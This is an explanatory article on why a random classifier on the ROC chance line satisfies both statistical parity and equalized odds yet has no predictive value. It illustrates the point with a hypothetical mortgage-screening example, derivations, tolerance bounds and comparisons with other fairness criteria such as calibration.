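# Random classifiers and equalized odds: why satisfying fairness criteria on the ROC chance line is not a useful result

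## Classifiers, error rates and group fairness criteria

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, treat, hire or detain. Classifiers make mistakes, which may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of group fairness criteria, which require a particular rate to be the same for every group.

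Two of the best-known group fairness criteria are statistical parity, which requires a classifier to select the same share of each group, and equalized odds, which requires it to have the same error rates in each group. If the trait to be predicted is more common in one group than in another, a classifier can satisfy both criteria exactly only if it flags people with the trait and people without it at the same rate. Such a classifier, for example a lottery, predicts nothing. This result is easy to prove and doesn't help anyone who wants a prediction, but it matters to anyone who uses the criteria to judge a working system.

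### A bank with too many applications

This hypothetical example comes from *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) by Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak of the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. A bank receives more mortgage applications than its staff can investigate. It trains a classifier on historical data, using features such as age group, education, income and marital status, to predict who will repay a mortgage on time. Applicants whom the classifier marks positive go forward to a full investigation, and the others drop out.

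To test a classifier, the bank runs it on 8,000 applications whose outcomes it already knows. Experienced workers submitted 6,000 of the applications, and 2,000 of these workers repaid on time. Young workers submitted the other 2,000, and 200 of these workers repaid on time. A group's base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of its members who are actually positive (here, those who repaid on time). The base rate is therefore one third for experienced workers and one tenth for young workers.

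Many classifiers compute a score for each person and then mark everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, illustrates this with the body mass index. The score is weight divided by the square of height, and labeling anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes turns it into a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms but also the number of real cases that the classifier catches. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, which is a reason to set a high threshold.

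### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Once the bank compares the marks with what happened, every applicant falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is someone the classifier marked positive who did repay, and a false positive (FP) is someone it marked positive who did not. A false negative (FN) is someone it rejected who would have repaid. A true negative (TN) is someone it rejected who did not repay. Four rates follow from these counts, and each of them can differ from group to group:

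- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual positives that the classifier marks positive.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of actual negatives that the classifier marks positive.
- Selection rate: (TP + FP) / everyone in the group, the share that the classifier marks positive, whether rightly or wrongly.
- Positive predictive value: PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive marks that are right.

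People confuse these rates by using the wrong denominator. TPR is the share of people who repaid that the classifier predicted positive, and FPR is the same share among people who did not repay. PPV is the share of people predicted positive who repaid. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong denominator when it defines the false positive rate as the share of errors among all the people predicted positive, which is 1 minus PPV.

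Whether a positive classification is good for the person classified depends on the application. For the mortgage applicants it is good news, and a false positive benefits the applicant, at least at first. In criminal justice a positive classification usually means that a tool predicts a new offence, and a false positive can deprive an innocent person of their liberty. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion. It does not affect the mathematics, but it changes which error people complain about.

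### The ROC plane

A classifier's TPR and FPR together define a point in the ROC plane, which has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing.

A perfect classifier sits in the top left corner of the ROC plot because it labels every actual positive, and no actual negative, as positive. A classifier in the bottom right corner gets every case wrong. A classifier that labels nobody positive sits at the bottom left, and one that labels everybody positive sits at the top right. These are the constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer. If a classifier uses a score, lowering its threshold moves its point along a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right.

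The diagonal between the two constant classifiers is the chance line, where TPR equals FPR. Random classifiers lie on it. Suppose the bank ignores the applications and marks each person positive with a probability of 0.3. On average it will mark 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so its classifier is at the point (0.3, 0.3). A different probability gives a different point on the same line.

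A classifier's height above the chance line measures how far it separates the two classes:

J = TPR − FPR

W. J. Youden proposed this number in 1950 as a measure of how good a diagnostic test is, and medical statisticians still call it Youden's J. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it informedness and explains it through betting. A bettor who guesses at fair odds breaks even in the long run, and informedness measures the advantage of a bettor who knows something. J is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for every classifier on the chance line, and negative below the line. Predictions from a classifier below the line are misleading but still carry information, because reversing all of them gives a classifier equally far above the line.

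*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* points out, for medical tests, that J weighs the two kinds of error equally, so it is a good summary only where they are about equally serious. This hardly matters for spotting a classifier whose marks carry no information about the outcome. Plain accuracy, the share of all marks that are right, is much worse for that purpose. A classifier that rejects every young applicant is correct for 90% of them, because 90% do not repay, but its J is zero.

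Each group has its own point on the ROC plot. A classifier's point may be far above the chance line for experienced workers and barely above it for young ones. Most of the fairness criteria are easiest to picture as conditions on where these points lie.

### The criteria and the complaints behind them

Statistical parity, often called demographic parity, holds when the selection rate is the same in every group. It addresses the complaint "people like me are picked less often". A large practical advantage is that it can be checked from the selection rates alone, without knowing who would have repaid.

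*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes three ways to satisfy statistical parity and still treat individuals unfairly. An organisation that does not understand a group's culture may look for talent in the wrong place and pick the wrong members of the group, even if it picks them at the rate parity requires. A malicious organisation may deliberately pick unqualified members so that it can use their failure to justify discrimination later. Finally, parity for a group as a whole does not guarantee parity for its subgroups.

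Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, added that statistical parity can forbid perfect prediction. At the bank, a classifier that made no errors would violate statistical parity because it would select a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones. They instead proposed equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies and which rules out a classifier that is accurate only for the majority.

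Equalized odds holds when TPR and FPR are each the same in every group, so the groups' points coincide on the ROC plane. It addresses the complaint that someone from another group with the same actual outcome had a different chance of a positive prediction. *FairBED* (2026) contrasts it with statistical parity by describing it as parity in errors rather than in selection rate. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker form, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPR. The groups' points then lie at the same height but may differ horizontally. In lending, equal opportunity addresses the complaint of people who would have repaid but had a smaller chance of a loan because of their group.

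Both criteria rely on the recorded outcome. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that if the outcome labels come from past discriminatory judgments, a better fairness score does not mean that anyone has received justice. This is more of a concern for a label like "good employee", which is often a manager's opinion, than for repayment on time, which is fairly objective.

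Predictive parity holds when PPV is the same in every group, so that a positive mark is right equally often. When it fails, the complaint is that a positive mark means less for one group than for another. According to *FairBED*, healthcare increasingly prioritizes this criterion. Unlike equalized odds, it depends on the base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that if the groups' base rates change while the true and false positive rates in each group stay the same, equalized odds is preserved but predictive parity may not be.

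Calibration is the corresponding idea for scores. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of r, a share r is actually positive, so 70% of loan applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. When this fails within a group, the score overstates or understates how likely that group's members are to be positive. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and everyone above it has a score of 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. A positive prediction is then right 60% of the time in the first group and 90% of the time in the second, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

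These complaints came into conflict in a public dispute in 2016 that started much of the present literature. The dispute was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label, which is a complaint about FPR. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups, which is predictive parity. The data supported both claims. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the same data, with base rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, consistent with predictive parity at the disputed thresholds, but its error rates differed between the groups across thresholds. Chouldechova also proved that when base rates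 differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, provided that its high-risk labels are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the dispute over fairness criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "like" can mean people with the same outcome, who should then get the same score, or people with the same score, who should then be equally likely to reoffend.

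The clash between fairness criteria was not new. *Classification* traces similar criteria back to educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1971 Richard Darlington compared four of them and used a diagram to argue that they were incompatible except in degenerate cases. The random classifier is such a degenerate case, but for a different pair of criteria from the one in the COMPAS dispute.

### Three classifiers for the bank

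Bargh and colleagues compare several classifiers on the 8,000 applications. Three are enough to show that a classifier can satisfy one of statistical parity and equalized odds without satisfying the other.

| Classifier | Group | TP | FP | FN | TN | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experienced | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
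| A | Young | 60 | 540 | 140 | 1,260 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | Experienced | 1,400 | 1,200 | 600 | 2,800 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| B | Young | 140 | 540 | 60 | 1,260 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| C | Experienced | 1,400 | 400 | 600 | 3,600 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| C | Young | 140 | 460 | 60 | 1,340 | 0.70 | 0.256 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Classifier A marks 1,800 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 600 of the 2,000 young workers. That is 30% of each group, so A satisfies statistical parity. In both groups, it also marks 30% of the people who repaid and 30% of those who did not, so it satisfies equalized odds. Both groups' ROC points lie at (0.3, 0.3), on the chance line.

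Classifier B has the same FPR as A but selects 70% of the repayers in each group. The two points again coincide, now 0.4 above the chance line, so equalized odds holds. Statistical parity does not hold, because B selects 43% of the experienced workers and only 34% of the young ones.

With C the selection rates are equal again: it marks exactly as many people in each group as A does. It has the same TPR for both groups too, so it satisfies equal opportunity along with statistical parity. What it lacks is an equal FPR. C wrongly marks 10% of the experienced workers who did not repay and almost 26% of the young workers who did not, so equalized odds fails. Its J is 0.6 for experienced workers and about 0.44 for young ones. (None of the three classifiers satisfies predictive parity, as the last column shows.)

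Bargh and colleagues write that someone who requires both statistical parity and equalized odds can call A fair and must call B and C unfair, though they add that A is useless for prediction. Judging the classifiers by the usual summary figures would lead to the same conclusion. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the gap between groups for statistical parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, and treats smaller gaps as fairer, with zero as perfect parity. Classifier A has a gap of zero on all three.

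## Why the chance line satisfies both criteria at once

Classifier A closes every gap because it behaves like a lottery, not because of the bank's particular numbers. A lottery that gives every applicant a 0.3 probability of a positive mark has a TPR and an FPR of 0.3. Every applicant is either an actual positive or an actual negative, so the selection rate is also 0.3, regardless of how many repayers a group contains. All three rates are therefore the same for experienced workers, young workers and any other group, so equalized odds and statistical parity both hold.

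Hardt and colleagues pointed this out for equalized odds in the paper that introduced the criterion. "It is always easy to construct a trivial predictor satisfying equalized odds," they wrote, by making decisions that ignore the features, the group and the score. Their examples were the two constant classifiers. For that reason, they assigned a loss to each kind of mistake and looked for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalized odds, rather than treating the criterion as a goal in itself.

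The probability has to be the same for everyone. If the bank drew experienced workers with a probability of 0.3 and young workers with a probability of 0.5, both groups would still lie on the chance line, but at different points, so both criteria would fail. The bank doesn't have to draw at random, though. It could mark every application whose reference number ends in 0, 1 or 2. As long as those numbers have nothing to do with repayment or age, the rates would be the same as in a random draw with a probability of 0.3.

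These are expected rates, and the rates in a single draw will differ slightly. Only 200 of the young workers repaid, so their observed TPR would typically be about 3 percentage points away from 30%. For the 2,000 experienced workers who repaid, the difference would be about 1 point. Classifier A shows the result without this noise.

### Why nothing better satisfies both

The converse takes a few lines of algebra. A group's selection rate mixes its two error-related rates in proportion to how many positives and negatives it contains:

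selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Since J = TPR − FPR, this is the same as:

selection rate = FPR + base rate × J

In words, the classifier marks a share FPR of everybody, and actual positives get an extra share J on top. Now assume equalized odds. FPR and J are then the same in both groups, so when we subtract one group's selection rate from the other's, the FPR terms cancel:

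gap in selection rates = J × gap in base rates

Statistical parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or J is zero. If the base rates differ, J must be zero, which means the classifier is on the chance line.

Classifier B satisfies equalized odds with J = 0.4, and the base rates differ by 0.333 − 0.1 = 0.233. The formula gives a gap in selection rates of 0.4 × 0.233 = 0.093, which matches B's actual rates of 43.3% for experienced workers and 34% for young ones.

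In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) derive this equation and call meeting both criteria "not particularly useful", since people normally want a TPR well above the FPR. Bargh and colleagues prove the same theorem and advise anyone who must satisfy both criteria despite unequal base rates to select at random.

A classifier that predicts repayment better than chance marks repayers more often than non-repayers. Under equalized odds, it therefore marks a larger share of a group with a higher repayment rate. This gap in selection rates grows with J, and for a perfect classifier, where J is 1, it equals the gap in base rates. Below the chance line, J is negative, which only reverses which group is marked more often. If any two groups have different base rates, both criteria can hold only when J is zero for every group, however many groups there are.

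If the base rates are equal, equalized odds guarantees statistical parity for any value of J, so the two criteria don't conflict. If a third of the young workers had repaid, classifier B would have selected 43.3% of both groups and satisfied both criteria while still being useful.

The theorem restricts only each group's average rates, so a classifier that satisfies both criteria need not assign marks at random. Within one group, it might have a J of 0.4 among applicants from cities and −0.4 among applicants from the countryside. If these subgroups were equally large and had the same base rate, J for the whole group would be zero. But for anyone who knows only a person's group and mark, the mark gives no information about the outcome.

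The result also applies to scores. Suppose a score has the same distribution in both groups overall, among actual positives, and among actual negatives. Then the bank's classifier satisfies both criteria wherever the bank sets the threshold, so J is zero at every threshold and the whole ROC curve lies on the chance line.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this version and extend it to fair representation learning. Researchers in that field try to transform the data before training so that the new features hide which group each person belongs to and every model built on them is fair. To guarantee this, the features themselves would have to satisfy both criteria. By the same argument, if base rates differ, such features are statistically independent of the outcome, so no model built on them can predict it. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that the field has produced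 so many methods because each approximates a goal that none can reach.

### The same result as two crossing lines

The ROC plane makes the theorem visible. Fix a selection rate s and ask which combinations of FPR and TPR produce it in a group with base rate b. Rearranging the first equation gives a straight line:

TPR = s/b − ((1 − b)/b) × FPR

The line slopes downwards because a classifier that marks more of the actual negatives as positive must mark fewer of the actual positives as positive to keep the total the same. Its slope depends only on the base rate. At the bank it is −2 for experienced workers and −9 for young ones. Most young workers don't repay, so even a small rise in their FPR requires a large drop in their TPR.

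Statistical parity at 30% means that experienced workers lie somewhere on the line TPR = 0.9 − 2 × FPR and young workers somewhere on TPR = 3 − 9 × FPR. Equalized odds means that both groups lie at the same point. The lines have different slopes, so they cross only once, at (0.3, 0.3). Bargh and colleagues show that for any selection rate s, the crossing is at (s, s), on the chance line. Marking everyone with probability s produces a selection rate of s whatever the base rate, so every group's line passes through that point.

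Classifier C has one group on each line, with experienced workers at (0.1, 0.7) and young workers at (0.256, 0.7). The bank could move both points down their lines towards the crossing while keeping the two TPRs equal. The gap in FPR would shrink steadily, from 0.156 at a TPR of 0.7 to 0.078 at a TPR of 0.5, but it would reach zero only at (0.3, 0.3), where C becomes identical to A.

Bargh and colleagues also plot a good score with the same ROC curve for both groups. The two lines cross that curve at different points, so the bank can reach parity by setting a separate threshold for each group. Young workers then get the more lenient threshold, which gives them a higher TPR and FPR.

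### What small tolerances allow

Nobody measures gaps of exactly zero on real data, so the practical question is what happens when both criteria hold roughly. Call the experienced workers group 1 and the young workers group 2. If we subtract the selection rates again, this time without assuming equalized odds, and solve for the young workers' J, we get:

(b₁ − b₂) × J₂ = (selection rate₁ − selection rate₂) − [b₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₂) + (1 − b₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂)]

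The square bracket is a weighted average of the gap in TPR and the gap in FPR, so it cannot be larger than the larger of the two. That gives an upper limit on J, and swapping the groups gives the same limit for the experienced workers:

J ≤ (parity gap + largest odds gap) / base-rate gap

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general form of this bound that also covers features. If both gaps on the right-hand side are zero, J is zero, as before.

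Suppose the bank accepts a gap of 0.05 on each criterion. J can then be as high as (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.233 = 0.43, which is higher than classifier B's. For example, a classifier could have an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.62 for experienced workers, and an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.67 for young ones. J is then 0.42 in both groups, the FPR and TPR gaps are both 0.05, and the selection rates are 34% and 29.2%. This classifier passes both criteria because it splits the inequality between them, whereas B failed at the same tolerance because all of its inequality was in the selection rates. The bank's data may not be good enough to build such a classifier.

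The base-rate gap decides how strict a tolerance is. The table gives the highest possible J for the bank and for three datasets on which Matsui Smola and Smola report the gap. Adult Income and the Californian data are about predicting people's income, and COMPAS is about reoffending. (The COMPAS gap is slightly larger than in Chouldechova's figures because the selection of defendants is different.)

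| Data | Groups | Base-rate gap | Highest J if both gaps are at most 0.01 | Highest J if both gaps are at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank example | experienced and young workers | 0.233 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Adult Income | men and women | 0.199 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Californian income data | white and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.23 | no limit |

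On the Californian data, a tolerance of 0.05 on both criteria doesn't restrict J at all, because the formula gives a limit above 1. At 0.01 the restriction is severe everywhere. So the exact theorem, taken alone, makes the two criteria look less compatible than they are in practice, and a system that roughly satisfies both may still be useful.

Such a system may also be useless, because the bound sets only a maximum for J, and a lottery has a J of 0. A bank that reports gaps below 0.05 on both criteria could have a J anywhere from 0 to 0.43.

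Some rules reach the ceiling, so it cannot be lowered. If the bank applies classifier B to a randomly chosen half of the applicants and rejects the rest, TPR and FPR both halve, to 0.35 and 0.15, and remain equal across groups. J and the gap in selection rates also halve, to 0.2 and 0.047. Matsui Smola and Smola use this construction to show that, for classifiers with exact equalized odds, J and the gap in selection rates shrink in proportion until both reach zero.

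They also turn the result into a minimum number of mistakes. Let p be the share of all applicants who repay, 27.5% at the bank. A classifier with exact equalized odds is wrong about at least this share of people:

(the smaller of p and 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / base-rate gap)

With a parity gap of 0.05, the bank must be wrong about at least 21.6% of applicants. Reducing the gap to zero raises the minimum to 27.5%, which the bank could also achieve by rejecting everybody.

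### Three outcomes instead of two

The proof assumed only two kinds of people, those who repay on time and those who don't. *Classification* notes that the theorem is false when the outcome can take more than two values but gives no example. One is easy to construct.

Suppose the bank records three outcomes: default, late repayment and repayment on time. In both groups, it accepts 10% of the people who would default, 50% of those who would repay late and 90% of those who would repay on time.

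| | Default | Late | On time | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, both groups | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Share of group 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.50 |
| Share of group 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.50 |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds in the general sense that people with the same outcome have the same chance of acceptance in either group. It also satisfies statistical parity, accepting 50% of each group. Yet it is far from random, since someone who would repay on time is nine times as likely to be accepted as someone who would default.

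The two groups have equal selection rates because group 1 has more people at both extremes and group 2 has more in the middle. The extra defaulters in group 1 lower its selection rate by exactly as much as the extra punctual payers raise it. This cannot happen with two outcomes, because a group with a larger share of positives has an equally smaller share of negatives, and there is no third outcome to offset the difference.

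With three outcomes, a rule has three acceptance rates, and parity between two groups imposes one equation on them. For the shares above, that equation requires the acceptance rate for late payers to be the average of the other two. Lotteries satisfy it, but so do many informative rules. A third group with a different mix of outcomes adds a second equation, which usually leaves only the lotteries.

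The exception also depends on how many outcomes an auditor distinguishes. Suppose the auditor uses the same decisions but counts only repayment on time as a success. The base rates are now 0.4 and 0.2, and TPR is 0.9 in both groups. However, FPR is 0.23 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 2, because more of group 2's "failures" are late payers, whom the bank accepts fairly often. Equalized odds therefore fails, as it must for an informative classifier with parity and unequal base rates.

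This matters because many yes-or-no outcomes simplify something more complex. *Classification* uses American credit data in which the outcome is whether someone was at least 90 days late on an account, had a public record item, or had a new collection account. It notes that any single yes-or-no measure of a borrower's performance is typically an oversimplification.

### How a lottery does on other criteria

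A random classifier also satisfies fairness criteria other than statistical parity and equalized odds. The table shows how a random classifier with probability p, between 0 and 1, performs on ten criteria when base rates differ. In the formulas, b is a group's base rate.

| Criterion | Value for a random classifier | Satisfied? | Classifier A: experienced, young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | selection rate is p | yes | 0.30, 0.30 |
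| Parity among people with, say, the same education | selection rate is p at every level | yes | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR are p | yes | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Equal AUC | AUC is 1/2 | yes | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Unawareness | the rule does not use the group | yes | |
| Individual fairness | everyone has the same chance | yes | |
| Predictive parity | PPV is b | no | 0.33, 0.10 |
| Calibration within groups | a share b of those with score p are positive | no | 0.33, 0.10 (for a score of 0.30) |
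| Equal ratio of false positives to false negatives | (1 − b)p / (b(1 − p)) | no | 0.86, 3.86 |
| Equal accuracy | bp + (1 − b)(1 − p) | only if p = 1/2 | 0.57, 0.66 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. If scores are unrelated to outcomes, AUC is 1/2 in every group.

A lottery also satisfies individual fairness, which *Fairness Through Awareness* introduced as an alternative to comparing groups. The definition starts from a distance that measures how similar any two people are for the task. A classifier, which may use chance, is fair if the difference between two people's probabilities of each outcome is no larger than the distance between them. A lottery gives everyone the same probabilities, so the difference is always zero and the condition holds. The paper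 acknowledges that such a classifier always exists and that the choice among fair classifiers must therefore depend on their usefulness. Harvard's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a set of course notes, makes the same observation and adds that the classifier would likely be useless.

Predictive parity fails because a random sample of a group contains repayers in the same proportion as the group, and that proportion differs between groups. Equal accuracy fails because A rejects 70% of everyone, and rejections are more often correct for young workers, a smaller share of whom repay. A is therefore more accurate for young workers. At p = 1/2, the classifier is right half the time for every group.

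A fails the last four rows because the groups' base rates differ, not because it is a lottery. B, which is informative, also fails predictive parity, and if the base rates were equal, a lottery whose probability matched them would pass every row in the table. Each of the ten criteria either makes a comparison or restricts what the rule may use, and none sets a minimum for how well the classifier must predict.

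### The base-rate score and the other impossibility results

Calibration also has a trivial solution. The bank can give every experienced worker a score of 0.333 and every young worker a score of 0.1, ignoring all other information. A third of the people with a score of 0.333 repay, and a tenth of those with a score of 0.1 do, so the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, note that a group's base rate is the only constant score that is calibrated for that group.

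The base-rate score uses only an applicant's group, whereas a lottery uses no information about applicants. Every member of a group gets the same score, so within a group it ranks applicants no better than a lottery does. Its AUC is 1/2 among experienced workers and 1/2 among young ones. For all applicants together the AUC is 0.61, and everything above 1/2 comes from ranking one group over the other. At any threshold between 0.1 and 0.333, the bank accepts every experienced worker and no young worker. This puts the two groups at opposite ends of the chance line, with the largest possible violations of both statistical parity and equalized odds.

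The result behind the COMPAS dispute has a similar geometry. For a score, replace TPR with the average score among actual positives, and FPR with the average score among actual negatives. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average equals its base rate, so the two averages must satisfy:

average among positives = 1 − ((1 − b)/b) × average among negatives

This is again a line with a slope of −2 for experienced workers and −9 for young ones. It runs from the perfect score in the top left corner to the base-rate score at (b, b) on the chance line. The two groups' equal-selection lines met on the chance line, but their calibration lines meet only at the perfect corner. A calibrated score with the same two averages in both groups must therefore be perfect. Pleiss and colleagues use this picture, drawn with false negatives in place of true positives, as a short proof of a theorem from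 the year before.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among positives, and equal average scores across groups among negatives can all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The paper also proves that if these three conditions nearly hold, then prediction must be nearly perfect or base rates nearly equal. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the common base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions. This is again the trivial solution, which the paper describes as not particularly informative.

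Chouldechova's version for yes-or-no marks follows from one equation:

FPR = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates b, their ratios of FPR to TPR must differ. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal PPV requires the ratio to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

That leaves statistical parity combined with calibration or predictive parity. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, while statistical parity for a score requires equal averages across groups. If the base rates differ, no score can satisfy both, not even a trivial one.

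Parity and predictive parity are easier to satisfy together with marks than with scores. Garg and colleagues show that both can hold if the ratio of the groups' TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. At the bank, experienced workers' TPR would have to be 0.3 times that of young workers, so the bank would have to turn away at least 70% of the experienced workers who would repay.

Garg and colleagues also give an example of a calibrated score whose marks satisfy parity. Two groups have 100 people each, with base rates of 56% in the first and 51% in the second. In each group, 40 people have a score of 0.4. In the first group, another 20 have a score of 0.5 and 40 have 0.75. In the second, 40 have 0.5 and 20 have 0.75. A threshold of 0.49 therefore marks 60 people in each group. Equalized odds has to fail because the base rates differ and the marks are informative, with a J of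 about 0.26 in the first group and 0.18 in the second.

The options for an organisation that insists on two criteria depend on which two it chooses. It can satisfy calibration and equalized odds together only with perfect prediction, which no lender or court can achieve. No score satisfies both statistical parity and calibration. The organisation can satisfy statistical parity and equalized odds together only with a lottery, which anyone can run without collecting any data.

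## Why a classifier on the chance line has no predictive value

Before running any classifier, the bank knows roughly what share of each group repays. A mark has predictive value if it moves the bank's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying away from that share. A mark from a classifier on the chance line never does this, and the bank can check this in odds, bits of information or money.

### What the bank learns from a mark

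Odds compare the number of positives with the number of negatives. With base rates of one third and one tenth, the odds of repayment are 1 to 2 for experienced workers and 1 to 9 for young ones. A mark changes these odds through its likelihood ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains the ratio for medical tests as how many times more likely a result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive mark that is TPR / FPR, and for a rejection it is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). Bayes' theorem then gives:

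odds after the mark = odds before the mark × likelihood ratio

Classifier B has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3, so a positive mark multiplies the odds of repayment by 2.33 and a rejection multiplies them by 0.43. An experienced worker's chance of repaying rises from 33% to 54% after a positive mark and falls to 18% after a rejection. A young worker's chance rises from 10% to 21% or falls to 5%. Classifier A multiplies the odds by 1 in both cases, so the estimate stays at 33% for an experienced worker and 10% for a young one.

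*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) describes J as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. B has the same rates as a rule that is always right for 40% of applicants and decides the other 60% by coin toss. That rule would mark 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the repayers and 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the rest. A has the same rates as random guessing for every applicant.

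Mutual information measures the same thing in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* calls it the accepted measure of how much information a diagnostic test extracts. The formula that *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* gives for a yes-or-no test is equivalent to:

mutual information = h(selection rate) − b × h(TPR) − (1 − b) × h(FPR)

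Here b is the base rate, and h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty about an event with probability x. On the chance line, the selection rate, TPR and FPR are equal, so the terms cancel for every base rate.

Among experienced workers, the uncertainty about repayment is 0.92 bits. A removes none of it, B removes 0.11 bits and C removes 0.27. Medical tests often remove about as little as B. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, works through a study of 1,057 patients, 190 of whom had a blood clot in a deep vein. The initial uncertainty was 0.68 bits, and a blood test removed 0.125 bits on average.

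A classifier on the chance line doesn't help with totals either. Suppose the bank gets a new batch of applications and wants to estimate how many of the applicants will repay. If TPR and FPR are the same as before, the earlier equation for the selection rate gives:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / J

If B marks 40% of the new applicants, the estimated base rate is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.4 = 25%. The formula fails for A because A marks 30% of any batch, whether everyone in it will repay or nobody will, so J is 0 and the formula divides by zero. *On the True Number of COVID-19 Infections* proves that if a coronavirus test's TPR equals its FPR, even infinitely many results don't help estimate how many people are infected. If a classifier is just off the chance line, an estimate is possible but poor, because any sampling error in the selection rate is divided by J. At a J of 0.05, the error becomes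 20 times as large.

### What the marks are worth

Suppose each good applicant the bank finds is worth 4 units, and each file costs 1 unit to examine. The table gives the results for all 8,000 applications, with J calculated for both groups together.

| Rule | Files examined | Good applicants found | Value in units | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72.5% | 0 |
| Accept all | 8,000 | 2,200 | 800 | 27.5% | 0 |
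| A | 2,400 | 660 | 240 | 59% | 0 |
| B | 3,280 | 1,540 | 2,880 | 70% | 0.40 |
| C | 2,400 | 1,540 | 3,760 | 81% | 0.55 |

A is worth something, but less than examining every file. This is true of any lottery here. Marking each person with probability p has the same expected result as accepting everyone with probability p and rejecting everyone otherwise, so its expected value is:

p × 800 + (1 − p) × 0 = 800p

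At p = 0.3 this is A's 240 units. If a good applicant were worth only 3 units, examining every file would lose 1,400 units, and the best lottery would never draw anybody. For any payoffs, the value is a straight line in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and a lottery never beats the better of the two constants. It can only tie with them when both are worth the same. At the bank this happens when a good applicant is worth about 3.64 units, and every lottery then has a value of zero.

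The argument assumes that the value of one applicant doesn't depend on how many others the bank accepts, and that the bank is free to accept everyone, which it often isn't. If the staff have time for only 2,400 files, a lottery worth 240 units is better than examining nothing. But the lottery (A) finds only 660 good applicants, the average number in 2,400 files picked without regard to repayment. B marks too many people, so the bank would have to draw lots among them, and it would find about 1,127 good applicants. C finds 1,540 in the same number of files, and the 880 it finds beyond A's total are what prediction adds. Drawing lots may be justified for reasons unrelated to prediction, but not as a way to find more repayers.

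### Informative and accurate are different things

Rejecting everyone is more accurate than B (72.5% against 70%), even though it earns the bank nothing and B earns 2,880 units.

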